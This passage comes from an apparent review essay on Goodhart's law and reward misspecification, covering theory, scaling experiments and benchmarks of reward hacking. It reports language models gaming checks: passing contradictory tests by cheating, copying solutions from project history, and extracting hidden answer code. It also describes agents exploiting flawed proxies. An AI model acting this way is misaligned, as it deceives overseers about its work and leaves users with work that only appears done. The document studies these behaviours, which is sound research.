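However, ε has to cover the error in every state the agent can reach. The number of passed simulation tests may be a good proxy while Marklund and colleagues' energy-grid agent can change only the grid's software. Once the agent can rewrite the simulator, it can reach states in which every test passes and the grid is about to fail. The proxy is unchanged, but its error in those states is about as large as the whole range of the reward, so the bound no longer rules anything out.

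### Choosing the best of many options

A simple model shows what happens when an agent with a faulty score searches more options. Each option has a true value drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its score is that value plus an independent error drawn from the same distribution. The agent picks the highest-scoring of n options.

True value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of any score is true value. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, which makes the top score √2 times as high on average as it would be without errors. Half of that is true value, so the agent gets 1/√2, or 71%, of the value it would have got by using error-free scores.

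| Options searched | True value with a perfect score | True value with the faulty score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.95 |

As n grows, the true return and the loss both rise, and the loss stays at 29% of the return a perfect score would give. The distortion therefore "matters less" only in the weakest of the three senses, which is that the designer is still better off with the more capable agent. With a perfect score, the agent would have needed only about 56 options to reach a true return of 2.29, so the errors waste most of the extra search.

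Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the true value. If the two are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, the options that score above a high threshold m have an average true value of about

m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

The proof assumes that a is greater than b, but the slope is the same for any jointly normal pair. It has the same sign as a + c, the covariance between true value and score, so more selection helps if the two were positively correlated before selection and hurts if they were negatively correlated.

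They also find that the correlation between score and true value weakens among the highest-scoring options. In the example with equal variances, it is 0.71 over all options, and their formula gives about 0.14 for those with scores above 10. They call this case "benign" because the true value keeps rising anyway. So a score that no longer distinguishes well between the top candidates doesn't show that further search would be harmful.

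### Errors with heavy tails

Normally distributed errors become rare very quickly as they get larger. An error has a heavy tail if the chance that it exceeds x falls more slowly, for large x, than any exponential function of x. Suppose errors are always at least 1 and exceed x with probability 1/x², while true values are still standard normal. Then one error in 400 exceeds 20, but fewer than one true value in three million exceeds 5. A score above 20 is therefore almost always due to a large error and gives almost no information about the true value.

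More search then becomes useless. The best-scoring of 100 options has an expected true value of about 0.3, and the best-scoring of 10,000 has about 0.03. If the score measured true value perfectly, these would be 2.51 and 3.85. A random pick has an expected true value of 0, so as search increases, the true return first rises and then falls back towards 0, and the share of achievable value lost approaches 100%.

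Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, as the threshold rises, the average true value of the options above it falls back to the average of all options. This holds when the errors are independent and have a suitably regular heavy tail, and the true value has a sufficiently lighter one. They also prove that if the errors' tail is instead lighter than any exponential, the average true value rises without limit, as long as the true value itself has no upper limit.

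El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The example above shows the weak form. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form, in which options with a low true value tend to have large errors. The true value is never negative and averages 1, but as the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected options falls towards 0, the worst possible.

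Majka and El-Mhamdi report that, at a given threshold, this decline is faster when the error has a lighter tail. But a lighter tail also means fewer options pass the threshold. If one fixes the share of options that pass instead, the weight of the tail makes almost no difference once that share is small enough. In their formulas, the best-scoring millionth of options has an average true value of about one millionth, for both moderately heavy and very heavy tails. The decline here comes more from the dependence between error and true value than from the exact weight of the tail.

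Even when the error has light tails, stronger selection can stop raising the true value if the error depends on that value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error is normal when the true value lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The score is right on average at every true value, yet very high scores come almost entirely from options in the middle range. They state that the average true value of the selected options tends to 0, but it should tend to 1, because a high score still favours the better options within that range. In either case the average stops rising, whereas with an independent normal error it would grow without limit.

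Developers often try to limit the effect of errors in a learned reward by penalising a policy's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a base model. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when the proxy reward has a heavy tail. Suppose the base model's proxy reward exceeds x with probability 1/x². A new policy could produce outputs with rewards above a million once in every 10,000 attempts and otherwise behave as before. This would raise the average proxy reward by about 200, with a KL divergence of only about 0.002. Picking the best of ten ordinary samples has a divergence of about 1.4. The new policy behaves almost identically to the base model, so its true return may be no better.

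Training may not find such a policy, since many others also score well. Kwa and colleagues looked for evidence of the danger in two open reward models, one small and one with 7 billion parameters. Rewards looked roughly normal for the larger model on 16,000 texts written by a chat model, and for the smaller model on random text. The larger model's results on random text were ambiguous, with somewhat heavier tails than a normal distribution. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. Using the best one they found in 1% of responses would have added a divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. This suggests light tails, although no search could cover all possible texts.

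In other experiments, however, true reward eventually fell when a policy was trained hard on a learned reward. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those learned rewards depend on the true value. Capping the reward would remove a heavy tail, but it can introduce a new error. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to limit a loss once it exceeds the cap.

### Limiting how hard the agent selects

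A designer who doesn't know what the errors look like can limit selection directly. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilisation for this. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) motivates it with an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution of actions, such as what people ordinarily do. It ranks the actions by their proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how common they are in the base distribution.

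A quantiliser picks at random from the top fraction q of ordinary behaviour, as ranked by the proxy, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If ordinary behaviour causes an average harm of C that the proxy ignores, the quantiliser's expected harm is at most C/q. With q = 0.1, that is ten times the harm of ordinary behaviour, however well the agent ranks its options and however many it considers. A maximiser has no such limit because it may put all its probability on one very rare and very harmful action.

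Whether this limit helps depends on the errors. When the errors are normal, picking from the top 10% of scores yields an average true value of 1.24, compared with 2.72 for the best-scoring of 10,000 options. With the heavy-tailed errors, it yields about 0.7, compared with 0.03. A designer should therefore let the agent maximise when sure that the errors are normal, but not when worried that they have heavy tails.

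A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* describes Taylor's optimality theorem. If a designer knows nothing about the hidden costs except that their expected value under the base distribution is bounded, no method gives a better guarantee than quantilization. The comment also suggests sampling N actions and taking the best, which is simpler and almost as good. This makes any action at most N times as likely as it is under the base distribution, which is the same kind of limit that quantilization sets.

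The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* defends the assumption behind the guarantee by arguing that people may forget to mention some possible failures, but should not forget the ones they often commit themselves. The guarantee also weakens if the agent quantilises each step of a long task separately. With q = 0.5 and 20 steps, a particular sequence of actions can become 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely as under the base distribution.

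### What the proxy leaves out

The best-of-n model treats errors as random draws, but in practice many errors have a structure. One common error is that the proxy omits something the designer cares about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the world as a list of attributes and assumes the designer wants more of each. Limited resources force trade-offs between them. The proxy counts only some attributes, and the agent gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

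Their example is a system that recommends content. Its attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Those two start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and no attribute can fall below 0.

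| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Partly optimised | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| Fully optimised | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the agent makes the designer better off, because revenue and engagement had been neglected, and it reaches the best possible state. It then keeps shifting resources to the attributes in the proxy and leaves the designer worse off than at the start.

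Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, if the agent settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy must be at its minimum in that state. Otherwise the agent could lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. This need not be a disaster if the minimum is tolerable. But their main theorem gives conditions under which, for any utility level u, full optimisation leaves the designer with no more than u if the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough.

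The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy among all feasible states with utility of at least u. From there, the agent can raise the proxy by giving up a little more of the omitted attribute. The new state has a higher proxy than any feasible state with utility of at least u, so its utility must be below u. An agent that fully optimises the proxy will therefore end up in a state with utility below u.

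This argument requires the set of feasible states with utility of at least u to be closed and bounded, which rules out endless trades that leave the designer no worse off. Suppose giving up one unit of diversity always added one unit of revenue, and the designer valued both equally. Revenue could then rise and diversity fall forever without changing utility. The theorem therefore fits cases where the trade-offs get steadily worse for the designer, as they often do when one good thing is already plentiful.

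A more questionable assumption is that lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources. A recommender may score higher on its proxy by devoting no resources to the community's well-being, but actively destroying that well-being might not raise the score any further. The theorem describes omitted goods that keep competing with the proxy for resources however low they fall. For other omitted goods, the harm can stop much earlier.

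### Treating means as ends

A proxy can also be wrong by including too much, as when it rewards the agent for reaching useful intermediate states as well as for achieving the goal. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show that even a slight error of this kind can lead to the worst possible behaviour.

The environment has three states. The agent usually waits in a common state, where the reward is 0. If it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability p and reaches an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, where it earns a large reward M. After the goal it always returns to the common state. The designer wants the highest average reward per step.

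With p = 0.01 and M = 100, an agent that always moves on needs about 102 steps per round and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. One that stays in the intermediate state for ever earns −1 per step, the lowest average possible. Suppose the proxy reward in the intermediate state is 5 instead of −1. Under the proxy, staying earns 5 per step and going round earns only about 1.03, so a perfect optimiser stays. Its true return is then −1 per step, far worse than the roughly 0.48 per step that an agent choosing at random would earn.

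To show how small the error can be, Marklund and colleagues use a proxy that, up to scaling and a constant shift, is (1 − β) times the true reward plus β times the long-run value of each state. The intermediate state has a value of nearly M because the goal is one step away. The proxy therefore gives about βM − 1 per step for staying there and about pM per step for going round. Staying scores higher once β exceeds roughly p + 1/M, which is 2% in this example. For any fixed β, however small, the theorem applies when p is small enough and M is large enough.

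This is consistent with the uniform error bound. At β = 2%, the proxy is wrong by about 2 in the intermediate state, which is small compared with the reward of 100 for the goal. But the goal is so hard to reach that the best average reward is only 0.97 per step, which is less than the error.

The same values do no harm when the designer uses them as a potential. Potential-based shaping rewards the change in how promising the agent's state is, so the agent gains the value of the intermediate state once, on arriving, and gains nothing more by staying. Marklund and colleagues' proxy instead rewards the agent for being in a promising state.

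Learned rewards can acquire this fault from the way people make choices. Van Roy gives the example of a robot that should reach a treasure in a grid. Shown two short paths that both miss the treasure, people prefer the one that gets closer, even though the rewards along the two paths are equal. Marklund and colleagues prove that, if people compare single steps from the same starting state and take future rewards into account, the standard fitting method learns the long-run values and treats them as rewards. This is the extreme case, β = 1. In the three-state environment with p = 0.01, the optimal agent then stays in the intermediate state whenever M exceeds about 1.01.

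An agent trained with a learned reward on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge had to use a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. In a hypothetical example, an automated therapist for people with obsessive–compulsive disorder gets credit whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. It keeps assigning one-minute exercises and never cures anyone, because a cured patient would earn it no more credit.

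These cases share two features with the three-state environment. The agent can't return often to high-reward states, and it can easily stay in a state that can lead to high reward but gives little itself. The theorem covers only the three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues say that their definition of the error is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings. Still, both features are easy to look for, and many tasks have the first because they end when the agent reaches the goal.

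### How much information a safe proxy needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by the same three authors, examines how much information about the designer's preferences a proxy would need to contain to be safe at full optimisation. In this model, the proxy scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. The designer fixes it in advance, without knowing the details of the environment. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

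Marklund and colleagues start from the observation that a humanoid robot with a random policy will fall over and lie there, but a superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function will rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They call a result catastrophic if its expected true reward is below some threshold v, which lies between what the best random-reward maximiser achieves and what the designer would have with no informed agent.

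Let w be the expected true reward from maximising the best reward function chosen without any information, plus half the standard deviation of that reward. Let a be the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. To avoid catastrophe, the proxy must contain at least

(1/a) × [v log₂(v/w) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − w))]

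bits of information about the true reward. The expression in square brackets is a KL divergence, and it grows as w approaches 0. For example, if v = 0.5, w = 0.01 and a is one in a billion, the bracket is about 2.3 and the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A person's choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so comparisons alone would have to number in the billions.

A simplified version of their proof shows where the factor 1/a comes from. Suppose all possible outcomes are sorted at random into 1/a groups, and only one group is attainable in the actual environment, but the designer doesn't know which. The agent will find the attainable group and choose the outcome in it with the highest proxy reward. The designer must therefore make sure that a safe outcome has the highest proxy reward in most of the groups, which requires separate information for each of them.

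Marklund and colleagues argue that the total is unattainable in practice. In the energy-grid example, an outcome is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs. They say specifying one such record might take terabytes, and a sufficient plan might have to list millions or billions of them.

This estimate seems too high. By their own analysis, what matters is the information needed to identify some safe outcome, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, pointing to a safe one takes about 10 bits, even if describing it in full would take terabytes. Safe outcomes may be far rarer than that, but the length of a full description doesn't measure how rare they are. If w were as low as one in a trillion, the bracket would still be only about 19, and the bound would be about 19 billion bits, or 2.4 gigabytes. That is a lot to collect by asking people to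 compare outcomes, but people have written far more text than that, and some of it carries information about what they want.

### Testing the assumptions

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent. Learning that one outcome is good therefore gives no information about any other, even one that differs only in one line of a log file. No learning method could work under this assumption, since learning means using known cases to judge new ones. The need for separate information about every group follows almost directly from the independence assumption.

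Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a second theorem. They sort outcomes into known clusters, where outcomes in the same cluster have the same reward and rewards are independent across clusters. The bound has the same form, but a is now the chance that the agent can reach a given cluster. They then suppose that similar outcomes are about equally attainable. In the extreme case where either all or none of a cluster's outcomes are attainable, a cluster is no easier to reach than a single outcome, so the factor 1/a is as large as before.

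This reply depends heavily on the extreme case. Suppose a cluster contains a billion outcomes, each attainable with a probability of one in a billion, independently of the others. Then the chance that at least one is attainable is 63%, and the factor 1/a drops from a billion to about 1.6. Real cases will usually fall between these two extremes, but a broad cluster such as "the grid keeps running much as it does now" includes an enormous variety of detailed records, at least some of which should be attainable in almost any environment. The reply also leaves out rules that hold across clusters, such as that fewer blackouts are better. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to future work.

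They also assume that whether an outcome is attainable is unrelated to whether it is good. This is doubtful in the energy-grid example, because people built the grid and its surroundings to make good outcomes easier to reach.

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows its environment. No real agent does, but this is a reasonable description of the limit of increasing capability. An agent with an imperfect model would often fail to bring about the strange outcomes that its proxy overrates. The theorem therefore applies at that limit and doesn't estimate how capable an agent must be before the distortion causes problems.

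The formula also gives one reason to think distortion matters less to a more capable agent. An agent with more power over its surroundings can bring about a given outcome in more environments, so a rises and the required information falls. If it could bring about any outcome at will, a would be 1, and the designer would only have to identify one safe outcome. The theorem's danger comes from an agent that knows everything about its environment but can reach only a small and unpredictable part of the possible outcomes.

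Finally, the bound applies only to a proxy that stays fixed. It doesn't cover cases where the designer corrects the reward as the agent works, or where the agent keeps learning what the designer wants.

### Some optimisation, but not too much

Marklund and colleagues pair this warning with a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. Their agent stays near a default mix of policies unless its parameter λ is large. The default mix contains all the policies that do best when nobody knows anything about the environment or the designer's preferences. If some of these policies may turn out to be truly better than others, then for any positive amount of information, there is a proxy containing no more than that amount and a value of λ at which the agent beats the default.

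The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus independent noise. At λ = 0, the agent's true return rises with λ at a rate proportional to the variance of true return among the default policies. This rate is positive whenever the policies differ in true return, so a little optimisation must help. The noise may dominate the proxy, but on average it doesn't push the agent in a harmful direction while λ is small.

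If the conditions of the information bound also hold, and the default mix is broad enough for a large λ to produce the full optimiser, the true return must eventually fall below the default as λ grows, so an intermediate λ is best. The softmax agent with B at 3.1 was a small example, since its true return peaked near β = 1.7 and then declined. But with independent normal errors, the true value of the best-scoring option rises without limit as the agent searches more options, so restricting the search only lowers that value.

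The law also doesn't determine where the peak is or how high it is. Marklund and colleagues prove that a suitable proxy exists, but not that a particular designer's proxy is suitable. The proxy's score keeps rising after the true return peaks, so a designer who watches only that score can't tell when to stop. Finding the peak requires measuring the true return independently, at least on a sample of the agent's behaviour.

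## Experiments that vary capability under a flawed reward

Experimenters train agents of different capability on a faulty proxy, in tasks where they know the true reward, and score the agents on both. They can then see at what capability the true return peaks. They seldom train a second set of agents on the true reward, so they usually measure P(c), the true return of agents trained on the proxy, and not the loss L(c). If P(c) falls as capability increases, the loss has grown, but if P(c) rises, the loss may have grown or shrunk.

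### Nine proxies in four simulated tasks

Pan and colleagues ran one of the first systematic experiments of this kind. Their agents drove a few cars among simulated human drivers, set social-distancing rules during a simulated epidemic, gave insulin to a simulated diabetic patient, or flew the plane in the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty proxies for these tasks and trained neural networks of different sizes on each. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task.

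| Task | Proxies | True return fell in larger networks | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Epidemic | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The true return fell for five of the nine proxies, which shows that P(c) can fall in tasks of some complexity. Pan and colleagues chose the proxies themselves, so this proportion doesn't estimate how often real mistakes behave this way.

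In one traffic task, cars join a motorway from a slip road. The designer wants short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slows the other traffic a little. Larger ones stopped their car on the slip road and never merged. The many cars on the motorway then kept their speed, so the average rose even though the stopped car never finished its commute. Pan and colleagues call this kind of sudden change in behaviour a phase transition. Someone who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen no trend from which to predict it.

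In Riverraid, by contrast, the true return rose along with one proxy as networks grew. This proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earn points. Some agents did find a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level, where nothing can hit it. In the insulin case, whether larger networks did better depends on whose goal counts as the true one. They reduced the patient's medical risk, which the proxy rewarded, but used so much insulin that a patient who pays for treatment would have spent less under the smaller network.

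In most cases, the proxy and true rewards were clearly correlated across a policy's own runs, even after training, but the true return still fell as networks grew.

Pan and colleagues also varied capability in three other ways. They trained the Riverraid agent for longer, let the traffic agent choose its acceleration more finely, and gave the epidemic agent better information by testing more of the population. The true return eventually fell in all three tests. In the last two, however, the agents' new policies earned about the same proxy return as before. If capability means how well an agent maximises the reward it receives, finer control and better information did not make these agents more capable. These two results are a reason for concern about proxies, but they are weaker evidence about capability than the results for network size.

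### The fitted curves for language models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied learned reward models as proxies. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and used most of these labels to train proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling.

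They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original. The gain in gold score, R, followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Both curves rise, peak and then fall. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), so halving β doubles both the maximum gain and the distance at which it occurs. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), which is much more sensitive to β. With α at 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.25 moves this peak from a distance of 2.7 to 20.

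Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 samples, then found that it predicted the gold score well with up to 60,000. They also found that β shrinks smoothly as the proxy gets larger, and that training the proxy on more comparisons leads to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. Independent, normally distributed errors could not have caused the decline, because the true value keeps rising under such errors. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the proxy's mistakes on text unlike its training data. For example, a proxy trained on comparisons that longer answers usually won may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

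So if capability means the amount of optimisation, the true return first rises and then falls. Capability can also mean the size of the model that does the optimising. The researchers compared the 1.2-billion-parameter model with one of 6 billion, using the same small proxy. The larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less from there to its peak. Both models peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy score and gold score, so the larger model did not overoptimise more. These results surprised the researchers, and a repeat with a much larger proxy gave similar ones.

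This result seems to support the view that distortion matters less to a more capable optimiser, but it rests on only two model sizes, and the gap that Gao and colleagues measured is not the loss from distortion. The gap is the difference between the model's proxy score and its true score, whereas the loss is how much higher the true score would have been if the model had optimised the true reward. The gap can vanish without reducing the loss. In the earlier example of choosing the best of 100 options with normal errors, the loss was 0.73. If the designer halves every score, each score matches true value on average, so the average gap is zero, but the agent picks the same option and still loses 0.73.

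Gao and colleagues infer that the larger model did not optimise the proxy more than the smaller one did, even though its answers were better from the start. If so, the two models differed in writing ability but optimised the proxy roughly equally. This shows that general ability can grow without making a model better at exploiting its reward, at least when the exploitation comes from a fixed training procedure. They also warn that none of their models was capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that are.

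### What the successors found

Some methods train the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. It also found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Less capable agents may exploit cruder errors, so they are not necessarily safer.

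Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write short stories. Another language model judged pairs of stories, either by answering directly or by reasoning first, and the writer learned from its choices. For a writer with 4 billion parameters, larger judges that answered directly led to better stories, even when the judge was larger than the writer. Larger judges helped less consistently when they reasoned first.

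Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the reference judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories than judges that answered directly, but in seven of eight matched comparisons the writers they trained reached a lower peak in story quality. In one run, a writer trained by a reasoning judge reached a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 that a writer with an untrained judge had reached by the same stage. The reference judge was a language model trained on Reddit votes, which it predicted 79% of the time. It also answers directly, so it may favour other judges that do. A smaller follow-up with a different reference was inconclusive.

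Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their model, the rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a given answer suits a given prompt with probability p. If the designer has M comparisons and the policy may diverge from the original by at most K, the expected gain in true reward is at most

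σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Two separate limits produce the minimum. A policy that stays close to the original can't concentrate on the best answers, however good its information is. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest, so the policy can do no better than pick the best suitable answer among those compared.

Once K passes log(1 + 2pM), more optimisation cannot raise this ceiling. More data raises it very slowly. If p is 1, doubling the ceiling set by 1,000 comparisons would take about 8 trillion comparisons. With the true reward, an agent's gain can keep growing in proportion to √K as long as there are enough answers to choose from. In this model, the loss from distortion therefore grows with optimisation even if the true return never falls.

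Aouad and colleagues, like Marklund and colleagues, make the unrealistic assumption that one answer's reward carries no information about another's. Still, when they trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted square-root-of-logarithm curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

### Why the true return turns down

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) gave a geometric explanation for the peak in these curves and tested how often it occurs. They generated grids, trees and random environments, drew a true reward at random, and made proxies by mixing it in varying proportions with a second random reward. They then increased the pressure to maximise each proxy, using agents that favoured high-scoring actions more and more strongly. In 19.3% of these experiments, the true return rose and then fell.

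Their explanation describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a shape with flat sides. A policy's return is a weighted sum of its frequencies, with the rewards as weights, so a reward function amounts to a direction in this space. Optimisation moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. If the true reward's direction is less than 90° away, the true return rises too. Eventually the policy reaches a side of the shape and can only move along it. Moving along that side to raise the proxy return further may lower the true return.

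In a small example, an agent divides its time among activity A, activity B and doing nothing. A is truly worth 2 and B is worth 1, but the proxy swaps these values.

| Stage | Time on A, B and nothing | Proxy return | True return | True return if given the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Side reached | ⅓, ⅔, 0 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Fully optimised | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

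At first, the agent gives up idle time for B, which both rewards favour. When no idle time is left, it can raise the proxy only by giving up A, and the true return drops back to where it started. The loss from distortion, which is the difference between the last two columns, grows throughout and is already 0.33 when the true return peaks. The 19.3% counts only the cases in which the true return fell, so it may leave out many in which the loss grew.

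The geometry also gives a stopping rule for a designer who knows that the angle between the two reward directions is at most θ. The designer should stop the agent when the proxy return gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction. In the example, θ is 60°, so the threshold is 1.22. The agent gains 1.41 per unit on the first stretch and only 0.71 on the second, so the designer stops it at the peak.

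The rule often stops much too early because it allows for every true reward within the angle θ, including the worst case. In the experiments it prevented every fall in true reward, but it lost an average of between 10% and 44% of that reward, depending on the environment. In about four runs in five, the true reward would not have fallen anyway. The rule also needs a reliable value of θ, which a designer could estimate only with some independent measure of the true reward.

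Karwowski and colleagues checked which features of an environment correlated with larger falls. The angle between proxy and true reward had the strongest correlation, at 0.29. Agents that discount later rewards heavily had slightly smaller falls, but the correlation with the discount factor was only 0.07. The number of states made no detectable difference.

### Cheating rates in current models

These experiments held the training method fixed and varied one thing at a time. Outside researchers can't do that with the leading language models of 2025 and 2026, because the developers train them privately. Instead, the researchers give finished models tasks with an exploitable scoring system and count how often the models exploit it.

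In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. They told the models to follow the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. In the version built from real software projects, the more capable of the eight models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the strongest of them, passed 76% of the tasks in which one expected value was wrong. The newer and more capable Claude models were an exception, cheating less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

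The widest comparison across model generations comes from Scale AI, a data and evaluation company. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 successful attempts at standard tasks, mostly in programming. They counted an attempt as a violation only if the record showed that the model deliberately used a specific trick and that the trick affected the score. The most common trick was to look up the correct solution in the project's stored history. The table gives the share of passed tasks on which each model cheated at least once.

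| Benchmark | Developer | Violations, older model → newer model |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Anthropic | Opus 4.7, 24% → Fable 5, 73% → Fable 5.1, 11% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI | GPT-5.1, 2% → GPT-5.6 Sol, 68% → GPT-6 Astra, 0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Anthropic | Opus 4.8, 1.5% → Opus 5, 4.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Anthropic | Fable 5, 1.5% → Fable 5.1, 3.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5, 1.3% → GPT-5.6 Sol, 12.8% |

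In the data up to the middle of 2026, cheating rose steeply with capability, but the next models from both companies reversed this trend on SWE-Bench Pro. Luo and colleagues offer the figures as description only, because the models did not all run under the same conditions, such as access to the internet or to the project's history. The small percentages are also based on very few tasks. For example, the rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench looks like a change from one task to two.

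Cheating on this scale makes capability hard to measure. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by the hours a skilled human would need. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

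Several other benchmarks suggest that stronger models cheat less. *SpecBench* (2026) gives programming agents visible tests, then scores them on hidden tests of the same specification. Strong and weak models did almost equally well on the visible tests, but the weak ones did much worse on the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden scores shrank as general ability increased, but never reached zero. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that cheating fell with capability among Anthropic's reasoning models, while o4-mini and GPT-5 cheated at a higher rate on problems with ambiguous instructions, though there were only nine such problems. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated and had the highest success rate, 88.5%, among the models whose figures were available for this report.

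A model's rate of reward hacking on one test is a poor guide to its rate on another. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted exploitable flaws in 21 text games and found that a model's behaviour with one kind of flaw did not predict its behaviour with another. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline on twenty programming tasks and concluded that the reward hacking reported in earlier Claude models had been resolved in recent ones. But Luo and colleagues cite an audit by Cursor, a maker of programming tools, of 731 attempts by the same model at its highest effort setting. The model looked up the solution in the project's public source in 57% of the attempts and searched the stored history in 9%.

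### Capability, opportunity and training

The results disagree partly because the tests differ in whether an honest solution can pass. No honest solution passes ImpossibleBench, so extra ability can only help a model cheat. SpecBench does have an honest solution, and a better programmer has less need to cheat. Greater ability can therefore raise the cheating rate on ImpossibleBench and lower it on SpecBench. *Coding or Cheating?* fits this pattern, since more of its models tended to cheat on the harder tasks.

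How often a model cheats also depends on its opportunity to do so. Luo and colleagues report that METR caught OpenAI's o3 cheating in 30.4% of attempts on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another, possibly because the model could see the scoring code in the first set. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the models, successful cheating dropped almost to zero, but honest performance also fell.

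A model's inclination to cheat can change while its ability stays the same. Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same impossible tasks with differently worded instructions. It cheated 92% of the time under a loose wording and 1% of the time under a strict one that told it to stop and report faulty tests. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. On the tasks from real software projects, an option to hand the problem to a human cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

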